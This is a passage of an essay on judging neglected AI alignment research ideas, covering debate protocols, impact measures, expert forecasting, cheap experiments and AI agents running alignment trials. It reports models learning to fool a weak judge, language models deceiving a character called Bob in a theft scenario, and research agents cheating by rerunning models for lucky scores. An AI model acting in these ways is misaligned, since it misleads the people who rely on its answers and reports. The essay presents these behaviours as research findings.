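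Barnes saw two remaining hopes. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, perhaps because honest debaters can usually find several independent lines of evidence. Or a better protocol might detect when debaters understand an argument well enough to know where any flaw lies.

Irving agreed with her. The post had already acknowledged that nobody knew whether most questions have stable arguments. Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, was less ready to agree, and thought the result should matter to people who hadn't realised the problem was only about accepting good arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also defend stability as a reasonable demand, because human judgements are imprecise and people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on a long series of them all being exactly right.

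Barnes has the stronger case on the narrow question, since the examples that caused the trouble are still unsolved. But the protocol has improved since 2020, when the recommendation was to trust only small or robust arguments. By 2026 there was an exact measure of robustness and a way to reward honesty when an argument is robust by that measure.

### Theory since then

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that subclaim. He never needs to know which subclaims are false.

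Their main example is a claim that is true if most published studies on a subject support it. The table applies their sensitivity measure, the same ρ as before, to three arguments with 99 subclaims each. The last column gives a rough estimate of how many debates it takes to catch a false answer with three levels of splitting.

| Alice's argument | Errors that would overturn it | ρ | Chance that Bob picks an error | Debates needed, about ρ³ |
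|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 subclaims must be true | 1 | 99 | 1% | 970,000 |
| A majority must be true, and she says 50 are | 1 | 50 | 2% | 125,000 |
| A majority must be true, and she says 66 are | 17 | 3.9 | 26% | 60 |

This protocol is also more reliable than prover-estimator debate, because honesty is the best strategy on each question, not just on average, and Bob can choose his strategy without guessing Alice's.

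Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's verdicts without access to how they reach them. The number of verdicts needed, including those that Bob predicts for himself, grows as ρᵈ. Suppose every claim in an argument needs two subclaims, and the argument is ten levels deep. To be right at least 90% of the time, Bob and the judge together need at least 0.8 × 2¹⁰, or about 820, of the 1,024 basic verdicts, which is little better than checking the whole argument.

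The 2020 objection no longer applies to robust arguments, but for fragile ones it is now an impossibility proof. The proof assumes that a protocol treats human judgement as a black box, using only its verdicts. Complexity theorists have made great progress on other problems by looking inside the black box, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that the same methods would work here, because they would need something like the program code for human judgement.

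Another limit, which Barnes and Christiano pointed out, is that debate checks step-by-step reasoning, whereas a model learns many things by finding patterns in data. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) takes up this point and argues that an AI's advantage over people may come more from facts it has learned than from computing power. For example, an expert translator may know that a sentence sounds wrong but have no argument that someone who doesn't speak the language could check.

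### What the new experiments tested

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train two language models to play prover-estimator debate about long reading passages. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing useful, and they did not become more truthful. Guan and Hou see a basic mismatch between the game's incentives and what models learn through training, and say that small scale alone doesn't explain the failure.

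That conclusion seems too strong, because a good protocol could easily have failed under the experiment's conditions. Both players started from a model with only about a billion parameters, and before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. The experiment also trained the estimator on verdicts about its individual subclaims, which the real protocol is meant to do without.

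Simpler debates have done better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the trained model learned to fool it, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When the judge also saw a critique from an opponent, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the true answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak for much longer. But the critic needed a word limit. Without one, its critiques kept getting longer and it won almost every time, because the judge was biased toward long answers.

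*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The judges chose between two statements on unfamiliar scientific topics, and about half had started with a mistaken belief. Hearing from a single adviser did not help. Weaker AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate beats a single adviser only if the judge is capable enough.

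These results are good reasons to keep working on debate, but they provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. Carro's debaters had three turns each of at most 100 words, and Kenton's critic replied once to a finished solution. Neither format lets a dishonest debater hide one mistake among a thousand steps. Irving had complained in 2025 that experiments since the original report were too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wanted future experiments to test whether debate gives the right answer with very high reliability, rather than whether it beats a baseline, and an accuracy of 57.6%, where guessing would give 50%, is far below that standard.

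### Questions to put to an old objection

A newcomer should first ask which version of the idea the objection applies to. The old objection to debate applies to long arguments that a single mistake can ruin. Someone using debate to weigh medical studies can largely set it aside, unless the evidence is close to evenly split. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having the debaters write proofs that a computer can check and keeping debate for less exact claims.

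The summary of an objection that people repeat may leave out its most important assumption. "Perceptrons can't learn exclusive or" omits the condition that the perceptron has a single layer, and "debate fails because of obfuscated arguments" omits the condition that the argument is fragile. It helps to go back to the original paper and list each condition its argument uses.

The newcomer can then ask what has changed. Faster computers don't remove the objection to debate, though they helped neural networks enormously. With the recipe for obfuscated arguments, Alice can double the number of steps Bob has to check by adding one more level. The extra computing power that lets the honest side check longer arguments also lets the dishonest side write them. Reviving fully recursive debate would take a new source of stable arguments or a way around the black-box assumption, and a more powerful model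 alone provides neither.

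## Asking the people who stayed away

Critics of debate published their main objection in enough detail for other researchers to spend six years working on it, but many other directions have critics who have shared their objections only with colleagues. A newcomer can still ask them. In 2019, one researcher publicly asked critics of his own direction, impact measures, what they thought of it.

### How an impact measure works

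An impact measure quantifies how much an AI's action changes the world. Developers subtract it from the AI's reward so that the AI tries to do its task while leaving other things alone. This way, they don't have to list everything it mustn't break.

Alex Turner, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, worked on a version called attainable utility preservation. It gives the AI some extra goals, which can be random, and estimates how well the AI could achieve each of them after a given action and after doing nothing. The formula is:

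adjusted reward = task reward − λ × average change in ability to achieve the extra goals

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies to increases in ability as well as decreases, so the AI is also penalized for gaining power it doesn't need.

Suppose a robot earns 5 points for a short route that breaks a vase and 4 points for going round it. Its one extra goal requires the vase intact, so breaking it lowers the robot's possible score on that goal from 10 to 0. λ times this loss is subtracted from the robot's points. If λ is 0.5, the short route is worth 5 − 0.5 × 10 = 0, so the robot goes round. If λ is 0.05, the short route is worth 4.5, so the robot breaks the vase.

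### Private doubts in a grant report

In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on risks to humanity's future, gave Turner $30,000. Oliver Habryka, who recommended the grant, wrote that work on impact measures was very unlikely to make much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment, and that a variety of other researchers he had talked to agreed. He was endorsing the way Turner did research and didn't want anyone to read the grant as support for impact measures.

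Readers learned from this that informed people had privately rejected the direction, but not who they were, how many there were or why. Habryka also said that other researchers whose judgement he trusted were excited about the work, and he probably wouldn't have recommended the grant without them. A newcomer who heard only about the doubters would have thought opinion was more uniform than it was.

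Turner responded by publicly asking for the best reasons for pessimism. He promised to reply only to clarify the answers, not to argue. He also distinguished between thinking that nobody can find a good impact measure and thinking that even a perfect one wouldn't help much. A working measure would answer only the first doubt.

He then gave himself five minutes to list his own reasons, and several were of the second kind. Competing companies might drop a penalty that slowed down training. If many groups could build powerful AI, the first to weaken the penalty too far could cause a catastrophe for everyone.

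Turner also quoted a concern from Paul Christiano, who expected AI to change the world faster and faster until people lost track of what was going on, without any single system having a large impact by accident. People in that position would want AI to help them negotiate agreements and improve institutions, and it is unclear what "low impact" would mean for such work.

### What the critics answered

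Daniel Filan's objection to impact measures was that every useful computer changes the world a great deal. It warms the air and alters when people do things, which affects later weather, who meets whom and which children are born. An impact measure would have to ignore most of these effects and count only the ones that matter to people. Filan suspected that teaching it the difference would take about as much human input as teaching an AI human values, and developers who had done that wouldn't need the measure.

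Victoria Krakovna had worked on another measure, relative reachability, which penalises an AI for making possible states of the world harder to reach. Her most serious concern was that a measure based on random goals would mostly track irrelevant facts, such as the positions of air molecules. Her second was butterfly effects, the large and unpredictable results of small actions. No action has a low impact if the measure counts these effects, but if it ignores them, an AI that can predict them better than people can might use them to get round the penalty.

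She also suggested partial remedies, such as having developers choose extra goals that cover a broad sample of what people care about. She thought this would probably be easier than teaching an AI human values in full.

Wei Dai expected impact measures to work in toy models and fail in the real world, where harmful side effects are too complex to capture. He thought Turner's version aimed only to prevent catastrophes, so an AI that relied on it could still do a lot of lesser damage and would be unsafe for everyday jobs.

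Rohin Shah had described a conflict between three things researchers wanted from an impact measure: that it be objective (independent of human values), that it be safe (preventing every catastrophe), and that it leave the AI useful. A strict penalty blocks valuable projects along with disasters, since both change the world a lot, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of what people value. Shah expected a strong trade-off between these aims and thought the researchers hadn't yet faced it.

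Several critics were less sure than Habryka's "very unlikely" might suggest. Filan said his view was more an impression than a belief, and that he couldn't convince himself that no good measure existed. Wei Dai called his own view an intuition. Abram Demski, who preferred AI systems that don't pursue any goal too hard, admitted that the theoretical solutions he would like best might be unattainable. Habryka may have consulted other people, but his report doesn't show whether the doubts he heard were this tentative.

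Krakovna proposed testing impact measures in larger environments, such as Atari games, to find out whether her concerns were fatal. Researchers had mostly tested the measures in gridworlds, tiny simulated rooms with a few dozen possible states.

Some people had also misunderstood Turner's method. He meant it to measure changes in what an agent can achieve, but they thought it measured changes in the state of the world. Turner thought only a handful of people had understood it. Krakovna replied that his language was too vague, and later said that Shah's explanations had cleared up a lot for her. If someone as close to the subject as Krakovna could misread the proposal, some of the private doubters may have rejected an idea that Turner wasn't proposing.

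### What became of impact measures

The closest thing to Krakovna's test came a year later, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020). It used SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which coloured cells live, die and spread on a large grid. The agent earns points for creating grey cells or removing red ones, and side effects are the damage it does to green ones. A small neural network generated the agent's single extra goal from what the agent saw while moving at random. The table compares this agent with one that had the same learning algorithm but no penalty.

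| Task | Side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create cells, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |

This result was better than the sceptics' arguments had suggested, and it weakened the claim that the method works only in toy models. But SafeLife is still a grid without air molecules, and Turner and colleagues tested the agent on the same game levels they had trained it on. Shah's trade-off also appeared, as the agent stopped moving altogether when they raised λ far enough.

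Turner came to agree with much of the pessimism. He wrote that he wasn't very excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI, and repeated his points about competition and gradual drift. He gave a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophes exists, but a 65% chance that some version of his method would solve side-effect problems for a very wide range of real tasks, as long as the AI was less capable than people. He valued the research mainly because it cleared up confusion, for instance about when an AI has reason to seek power. He later added a note to his old posts saying that they had wrongly treated reward as specifying an AI's goals, a problem he had not listed in 2019.

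The direction continued on a small scale. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviewed it and proposed further research. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) described impact measures as limited to fairly simple settings such as gridworlds, because they require observing the state of the environment, which real AI agents can't fully do.

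Meanwhile, the aim spread under another name. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's written rules for how its models should behave, tells them to minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones". In one example, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the model offers to archive them instead so the user can get them back. The instruction is in ordinary language and has no formula behind it. It largely avoids the problem of air molecules, because a language model has learned from human writing that people care about a lost email but not about a draught. Filan was apparently right that a measure would need something close to the human view of the world, but by 2025 developers could get much of that view from a language model.

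*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the formula but replaces the extra goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller AI models. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default, such as doing nothing.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports an experiment in which language-model agents could do each other favours, some of which risked harming an absent team. A penalty for that harm reduced the share of risky favours that caused it from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, and the success rate of those asking for help fell by the same seven points. Shah would have expected some loss like this, though it is fairly small for nearly halving the harm. Automatically telling agents about errors their earlier changes had caused seemed to help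 them keep doing favours in safer ways.

So far, the private doubters look mostly right about the core problems. Nobody has built an objective measure that would make a very powerful AI safe, and Christiano's point about gradual change still holds. Any who thought the idea had no practical use were less right. Their doubts may also have been partly self-fulfilling, since a direction that many researchers avoid has fewer chances to succeed.

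### How often experts predict results correctly

One case can't show how far to trust such judgements in general. Psychologists and economists have better data, because they have asked researchers to predict whether published experiments would replicate and then repeated the experiments.

In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015), Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues had researchers trade contracts that paid out if a psychology result replicated. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 30 cents, the traders as a group put the chance of replication at about 30%. The market correctly predicted 29 (71%) of the 41 replications finished by the time of the analysis, counting a price above 50 cents as a prediction that the result would replicate. The average answer in a survey of the same people before trading was right 58% of the time. The traders were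 too optimistic. Their average final price implied that 55% of the results would replicate, but only 39% did.

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects that used prediction markets and surveys to forecast whether findings would replicate. Across the 103 findings, about half of which replicated, the markets were right 73% of the time and the surveys slightly less often. A newcomer can therefore get most of the benefit by asking a few well-chosen questions, without setting up a market.

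Suppose the people who stayed away from a direction could, as a group, judge it with this 73% accuracy, whether it was good or bad. A negative verdict would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.27/0.73, or about 0.37, and lower a 20% chance that the idea is good to about 8%. That is a larger drop than low activity alone usually justifies.

But replication is easier to predict than the usefulness of a research direction. The traders could read a finished paper with a sample size and a p-value, and the question had a clear answer within months. A direction's usefulness may stay unclear for a decade, so researchers get little feedback on their judgement.

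### Forecasts by language models

Wen, Si and colleagues tested a closer question in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), asking which of two competing ideas from AI papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, had done better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas in language processing, human experts chose correctly 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that the team had trained on about 6,000 other pairs, and that could look up related papers, scored 64.4% on the same questions and 77% on the full test set.

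The experts' result is a reason not to trust a confident opinion about which of two methods will win. It is weaker evidence about whether they could recognise a hopeless direction, because both ideas in each pair had been good enough to appear in a paper.

When the team tried their system on ideas that nobody had published, its accuracy fell to 63.6%. A newcomer to a quiet direction usually has this kind of idea. Training on papers also exposes a model to few of the unpublished failures that the newcomer wants to know about. Without special training, OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, did no better than guessing. Models have improved a lot since then, so that result is a poor guide to current ones.

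Asking a model takes almost no effort, and a newcomer may learn of a flaw or a relevant paper. The newcomer should treat the model's output as one more opinion, but should not count it separately from a published critique that it may be repeating.

### Finding disagreement that people don't know about

Researchers may all believe that everyone else has given up on an idea. Dražen Prelec, H. Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published a method that can reveal this in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). They ask each person for an answer and for the share of the group they expect to agree with them. The "surprisingly popular" answer is the one that more people give than the group predicted.

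The method's best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but many of them expect most people to get it wrong. The right answer, "no", therefore gets more votes than the group predicted. Across several kinds of question, the method made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote.

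Suppose 40% of experts would favour a research direction if it were good and 10% would if it were bad. Each expert knows these figures and starts with even odds that the direction is good. Those who favour it should then think it 80% likely to be good and predict that 34% of the group will favour it. Those who don't should think it 40% likely to be good and predict 22%. The table shows what a survey would find.

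| If the idea is | Share who favour it | Average prediction of that share |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 40% | 27% |
| Bad | 10% | 23% |

Most experts reject the idea whether it is good or bad, so a vote would always go against it. But a good idea has more support than people expect.

The gap between actual and expected support is easier to trust than the conclusion that the surprisingly popular answer is right. That conclusion depends on experts having a reasonable picture of what others know, and for research directions, nobody can check it until years later. But if 40% of a field privately likes an idea when people had expected about 27%, a newcomer can see that the rejection is less unanimous than it looks.

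The survey needs to be fairly large. With twenty respondents, chance could easily produce a gap of 13 percentage points, but the same gap among a hundred would be fairly convincing. Researchers who already run surveys of research priorities, such as a 2025 survey of AI safety specialists, could add the second question with little extra effort.

### What to ask

A newcomer will usually be writing to five or ten people. "Is this promising?" is a poor question because "not really" is a complete answer to it. It is better to describe the idea in a paragraph, so that everyone judges the same version, and then ask:

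- "Who do you know who has tried this, and roughly how long did they spend on it?"
- "What went wrong, and at which step?"
- "Do you doubt that it can work, or that it would help if it did?"
- "Did you reach this view by looking into it yourself, or did you hear it from someone? If so, from whom?"
- "What result would make you want to spend a month on it?"

The first two questions separate a real attempt from a general feeling that somebody must have tried. If nobody can name a person who worked on the idea, the newcomer has some evidence that the field overlooked it. If three people name the same team, the newcomer should ask that team for details.

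Asking people where they got their view shows how many separate judgements there are. Four doubters who all got their view from the same talk count as roughly one judgement, as do several teams that stopped because of the same result.

The last question is what result would change the person's mind. Krakovna answered it without being asked. A reader asked Wei Dai whether any experiment would change his view, and another reader later pointed to the SafeLife results. If the person can name such a result, the newcomer has a possible first experiment. A person who says no result would change their mind may have a proof or may object to the direction's purpose, and it is worth asking which.

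### Who answers, and what they leave out

Turner asked only for reasons for pessimism, so he mostly got those. One commenter pointed out that his own five-minute list was one-sided and suggested making the best case for each side, then attacking both. A newcomer can do this easily by asking every doubter for the strongest argument in favour of the idea. A doubter who can't give one may not have thought about the idea for long.

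Turner's promise not to argue probably made people more willing to answer, but weak objections could then go unchallenged. Wei Dai said he would have preferred some argument, to see which reasons held up. Turner wanted to explain his ideas properly before debating them. A newcomer can hear people out and still test their objections by listening without arguing in the first conversation and sending a written reply a week later.

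Many of the people best placed to judge a direction work on a competing one. They may know the first direction's problems well and still overrate them, since they chose their own approach partly because they thought it was better. People who left a direction may want to believe it was hopeless, because otherwise they gave up too early. People who stayed have the opposite motive. The most informative answers go against the speaker's interest, as when Turner said he didn't expect his own method to restrain advanced AI.

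Politeness can also hide doubts. A senior researcher may call a stranger's idea "interesting" when they think it will fail, because an honest answer could start a long correspondence. Asking for a number makes the doubt harder to hide. "If a good team spent a year on this, how likely is it that you'd use the result?" is easy to answer in one line, and a reply of 3% is hard to mistake for encouragement.

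The newcomer should also ask people separately, before they hear each other's answers, and include some who considered the idea but never started. These people seldom appear in author lists, so the best way to find them is to end each conversation by asking who else once thought about working on the idea.

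## Testing a quiet idea cheaply

Some of the people a newcomer writes to will name a result that would change their minds. If the newcomer can test for that result in a week or two, running the test is usually better than another week of reading. When few failed projects are made public, even a thorough search barely changes an estimate of whether the idea is promising, whereas an experiment produces new evidence.

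Reading should still come first, because a published refutation may take only an afternoon to find. Reading is also better than testing when the main objection is a proof, which no experiment can overturn, or when the smallest fair test would take months. A newcomer can reasonably stop reading when new papers only repeat objections they already know.

### What a test is worth

A test's detection rate is the chance that it gives a positive result if the idea is good, and its false-alarm rate is the chance that it gives a positive result if the idea is bad.

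Suppose a newcomer gives an idea a 12% chance of being good, and that 70% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones pass the test. Of 1,000 such ideas, 84 of the 120 good ones would pass, along with 88 of the 880 bad ones. Passing therefore raises the chance that the idea is good to 84/172, or about 49%. Of the 828 ideas that fail, 36 are good, so failing lowers the chance to about 4%.

The value of the test depends on what the newcomer would do with the answer. Suppose a full project takes 12 months, and a good idea would produce results worth 60 months of the newcomer's ordinary work, while a bad one would produce nothing. Starting immediately would lose 4.8 months on average (0.12 × 60 − 12), so without a test the newcomer should leave the idea alone. With a test, they start only after a success:

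value of the test = p × d × V − [p × d + (1 − p) × f] × C − T

Here p is the chance that the idea is good, d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate, and V is the value of a good idea. C is the time the full project takes, and T is the time the test takes. A two-week test (T = 0.5) is worth 5.04 − 2.06 − 0.5, or about 2.5 months.

A test is worth nothing if no result would change the decision. If a good idea were worth less than about 25 months, even a successful test would not justify the project. If it were worth more than about 276 months, the newcomer should go ahead even after a failed one.

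The table shows how much reliability matters. Its last column gives the test's value in months before subtracting its cost.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Belief after a success | Belief after a failure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 71% | 1% | 4.7 |
| 70% | 10% | 49% | 4% | 3.0 |
| 70% | 30% | 24% | 6% | 0.9 |
| 30% | 10% | 29% | 10% | 0.7 |

### Making a failure count

For a good idea to pass, the newcomer must implement it correctly, try it under conditions where it can work, and measure the result precisely enough to see the effect. If each of these has a 90% chance, a good idea will pass about 73% of the time. If each has a 60% chance, it will pass about 22% of the time. A failure in that case is mostly evidence about the attempt, and it lowers a 12% belief that the idea is good only to about 11%.

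A newcomer can check the implementation by running the method on an easier problem where it ought to work. The right test conditions are harder to guarantee, as Google's cold fusion teams found. In alignment, the model has to show the problem the method is supposed to fix. A newcomer can borrow a rule for this from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), an Anthropic study in which AI agents ran many small trials. The study used only models that scored between 0.05 and 0.9, out of a perfect 1, on each safety benchmark before training. A model above that range has little room to improve, and one below it may lack the ability the benchmark requires.

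The same study shows that too few test questions can hide damage to a model's other abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged those abilities. The winning method passed in all ten main runs, even though it lowered the model's score for following instructions in every one, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. With 200 prompts, a drop usually had to exceed about 11 to 13 points to stand out from chance. They acknowledge that the check rules out only a collapse.

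A newcomer also has to limit false alarms. If they try five versions of a bad idea, each with an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, there is a 41% chance that at least one will appear to work. They should decide in advance how many versions to try, and reserve a second test for the best one. In the Anthropic study, each agent had to write up its method before seeing the result, so it could not change the explanation afterwards. They should also compare the idea with the best simple alternative, as the Google DeepMind team did when it tested sparse autoencoders against linear probes.

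### AE Studio's bet on neglected ideas

In 2023, AE Studio, a software consultancy with about 150 staff, announced a programme on neglected alignment ideas. The company had already used its profits to develop brain-computer interfaces. It argued that researchers had explored only a small part of a very large space of plausible approaches, so the popular ones might merely be the best of the few anyone had tried. If each of 100 neglected approaches has an independent 1% chance of being crucial, there is a 63% chance that at least one is.

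The arithmetic is right, but the 1% is only an illustration. AE Studio also assumed independence for simplicity, but many neglected approaches could fail for the same reason. Researchers would also have to recognise the approach that works. With the 70% and 10% rates above, testing all 100 would produce on average 0.7 real successes and about ten false ones, so most apparent successes would be false.

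AE Studio looked for neglected ideas that were also plausible and suited its experience in neuroscience and machine learning. A member of the team accepted that some approaches are neglected for a good reason.

### The self-other overlap experiments

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tested an idea from AE Studio that a language model might deceive less if it represented itself and other people more similarly. The idea draws on the finding that the brains of unusually altruistic people respond more similarly to their own pain and to someone else's distress than other people's brains do.

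The researchers gave each model pairs of prompts about stealing an object. In one prompt, the model played the thief and had to suggest a room to itself. In the other, the thief was a burglar called Bob, and the model had to suggest a room to him. The researchers measured how much the model's activations at one layer differed between the two prompts, then trained the model to reduce that difference.

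In the main test, the model and Bob are in a house with a cheap object in one room and an expensive one in another. The model and Bob both want the expensive object, but only the model knows where it is, and Bob asks it for the location. Sending him to the cheap object counts as deception. The team also wrote two new stories, a treasure hunt and an escape room, in which all three models deceived Bob at least 98% of the time before training. The table gives the share of deceptive answers.

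| Model size (parameters) | Before training | When asked to be honest | After training | Treasure hunt, after training | Escape room, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 0% | 6.6% |
| 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 0% | 0.5% |

Training each of the three models five times took about 65 minutes on one GPU. On a general test of ability, the smallest model did no worse after training and the others did slightly worse. Carauleanu and colleagues also trained a simulated agent that had learned to lure a second agent into a trap, and afterwards it behaved much more like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive.

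This was a good small trial because it took few resources and could easily have failed, but a bad idea might have passed it too. The training pushed the model to answer Bob as it would answer itself. A thief advising itself would choose the room with the expensive object, which is also the honest answer to Bob, so the model may have become less clear about whom it was advising without becoming more honest. Ordinary training on honest answers might have worked just as well, but the team compared their method only with the untrained model and a request to be honest. If a good idea would pass this trial 90% of the time and a bad one 50% of the time, the success raises a 12% belief that the idea is good to only about 20%.

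The smallest model's starting rate of deceptive answers also seems to depend on details of the setup. A workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports that this rate fell from 95.2% to 15.9%.

Critics on alignment forums pointed out that when a person wants coffee, the AI should bring the person a coffee, not get one for itself. One thought this problem made the proposal unworkable. Another expected a very capable AI to notice that it differs from other people, and perhaps to undo the training. A supporter replied that the method at least changes what happens inside the model, so a model could not satisfy it just by producing the right words.

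Carauleanu and colleagues anticipated the worry about mixing up self and other. After training, the two smaller models could still report where Bob believed an object was with 100% accuracy, and the largest with 95%. This shows that the models could track Bob's beliefs, but the coffee objection is about whose wishes the model serves. A small next test would be a story in which Bob and the model want different things and the model has to help Bob get what he wants. The test should include a second model simply trained on examples of honest answers.

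The programme's record is still too short to show whether choosing neglected ideas works. *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an entry in Arb Research's survey, estimates that 15 people work on it full time and lists three outputs. One is the self-other overlap paper, and the other two concern the mechanics of language models and their reports of subjective experience. No independent team seems to have replicated the overlap result. The entry also doesn't list the ideas that AE Studio tried and dropped, so readers can't use it to calculate a success rate or compare that rate with one for similar people working on popular directions.

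### When AI agents run the trials

AI agents can now do much of the work of a small trial. Chen and colleagues built research agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known alignment failures, including deception, power-seeking and sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents could see one another's results before trying again.

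The agents tried 1,601 methods. For every failure, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark they had not been trying to improve. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so a full run of five agents cost around $960, or about $6 per method, excluding GPUs.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety were each paid $150 an hour to spend up to eight hours developing a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the setup favored the agents, because the researchers could not see results and revise their ideas, and the agents' best method was the one with the highest of about 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge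 both problems and do not treat this as a direct comparison.

They also started 30 new runs from the human ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents in both groups had read the same published research, so human ideas may still be useful, but the result suggests that an experienced person's first idea adds little on problems with good benchmarks and a large literature.

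The agents mostly followed that literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one established approach, and for power-seeking 95% used another. Chen and colleagues then ran agents whose proposals had to be rated as novel by another model. These agents matched or beat the others on the benchmarks. In a separate audit of behaviour, their methods did much better on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy. Agents are unlikely to choose a quiet idea themselves, so someone who wants them to try one should assign it.

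Shortening the test also helps less than one might expect with a single idea. In the worked example, the two-week test is worth running if the idea has at least a 4.9% chance of being good. If the test took no time, that threshold would fall only to 3.4%, because false alarms would still lead to wasted projects. Cutting the false-alarm rate of that instant test from 10% to 1% would lower the threshold to about 0.4%. Once a test is fairly short, making it more reliable helps more than making it even shorter. Agents can also create false alarms by cheating. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of the trials, and in two-thirds of those cases the agent had rerun the same model to try for a lucky score.

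### Why research without a clear score is harder

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents could produce convincing but wrong safety research even without trying to sabotage it. It distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear criteria for success. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks reliably, but the danger comes from those where human judgement is systematically wrong.

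Developers train agents partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Agents built from the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so ten of their papers may seem to support a conclusion independently when all rely on one false assumption. Later experiments would eventually expose the error in most sciences, but in alignment a developer might release a dangerous system first.

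Bowkis and colleagues list choosing between research directions as one of these hard tasks. An agent that dismisses a quiet direction may therefore be making a mistake its user can't easily detect.

Chen and colleagues largely accept this argument, which is partly why they chose failures with public benchmarks. In another version of their study, more narrowly titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), they warn that the results may not extend to open-ended research. The experiments make Bowkis and colleagues' pessimism less convincing for problems with a good benchmark, but hardly affect it for other problems.

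### A failed attempt that was close to working

Mathematics is a good subject for low-effort trials because a computer can check a proof, which makes false positives very rare. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) presents faster methods for two famous problems. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest distance between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps.

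Many computer scientists believed that nobody could lower either exponent. They used these two hypotheses to explain why researchers had made little progress on other problems. If a faster method for some problem would also give a faster method for 3SUM, there seemed little point in looking for one.

The evidence for the hypotheses was partly that no one had refuted them. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch reproduced a note from about two years earlier. His first reason for believing the hypotheses was that many people had tried to find faster methods and failed, though he added that this was not mathematical evidence. By the time he posted the note, OpenAI had refuted a third hypothesis that he had supported in the same way.

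Anthropic's Claude found the algorithm that refuted the 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and extended it. The exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for shortest paths. For a list of a million numbers, the lower 3SUM exponent reduces the work by about 1%, and the new method has so much fixed overhead that it may be useless in practice. Decades of failed attempts were fair evidence against a big, easy improvement, but poor evidence against any improvement at all. Gasarch still doubts that anyone will find a much faster method for 3SUM.

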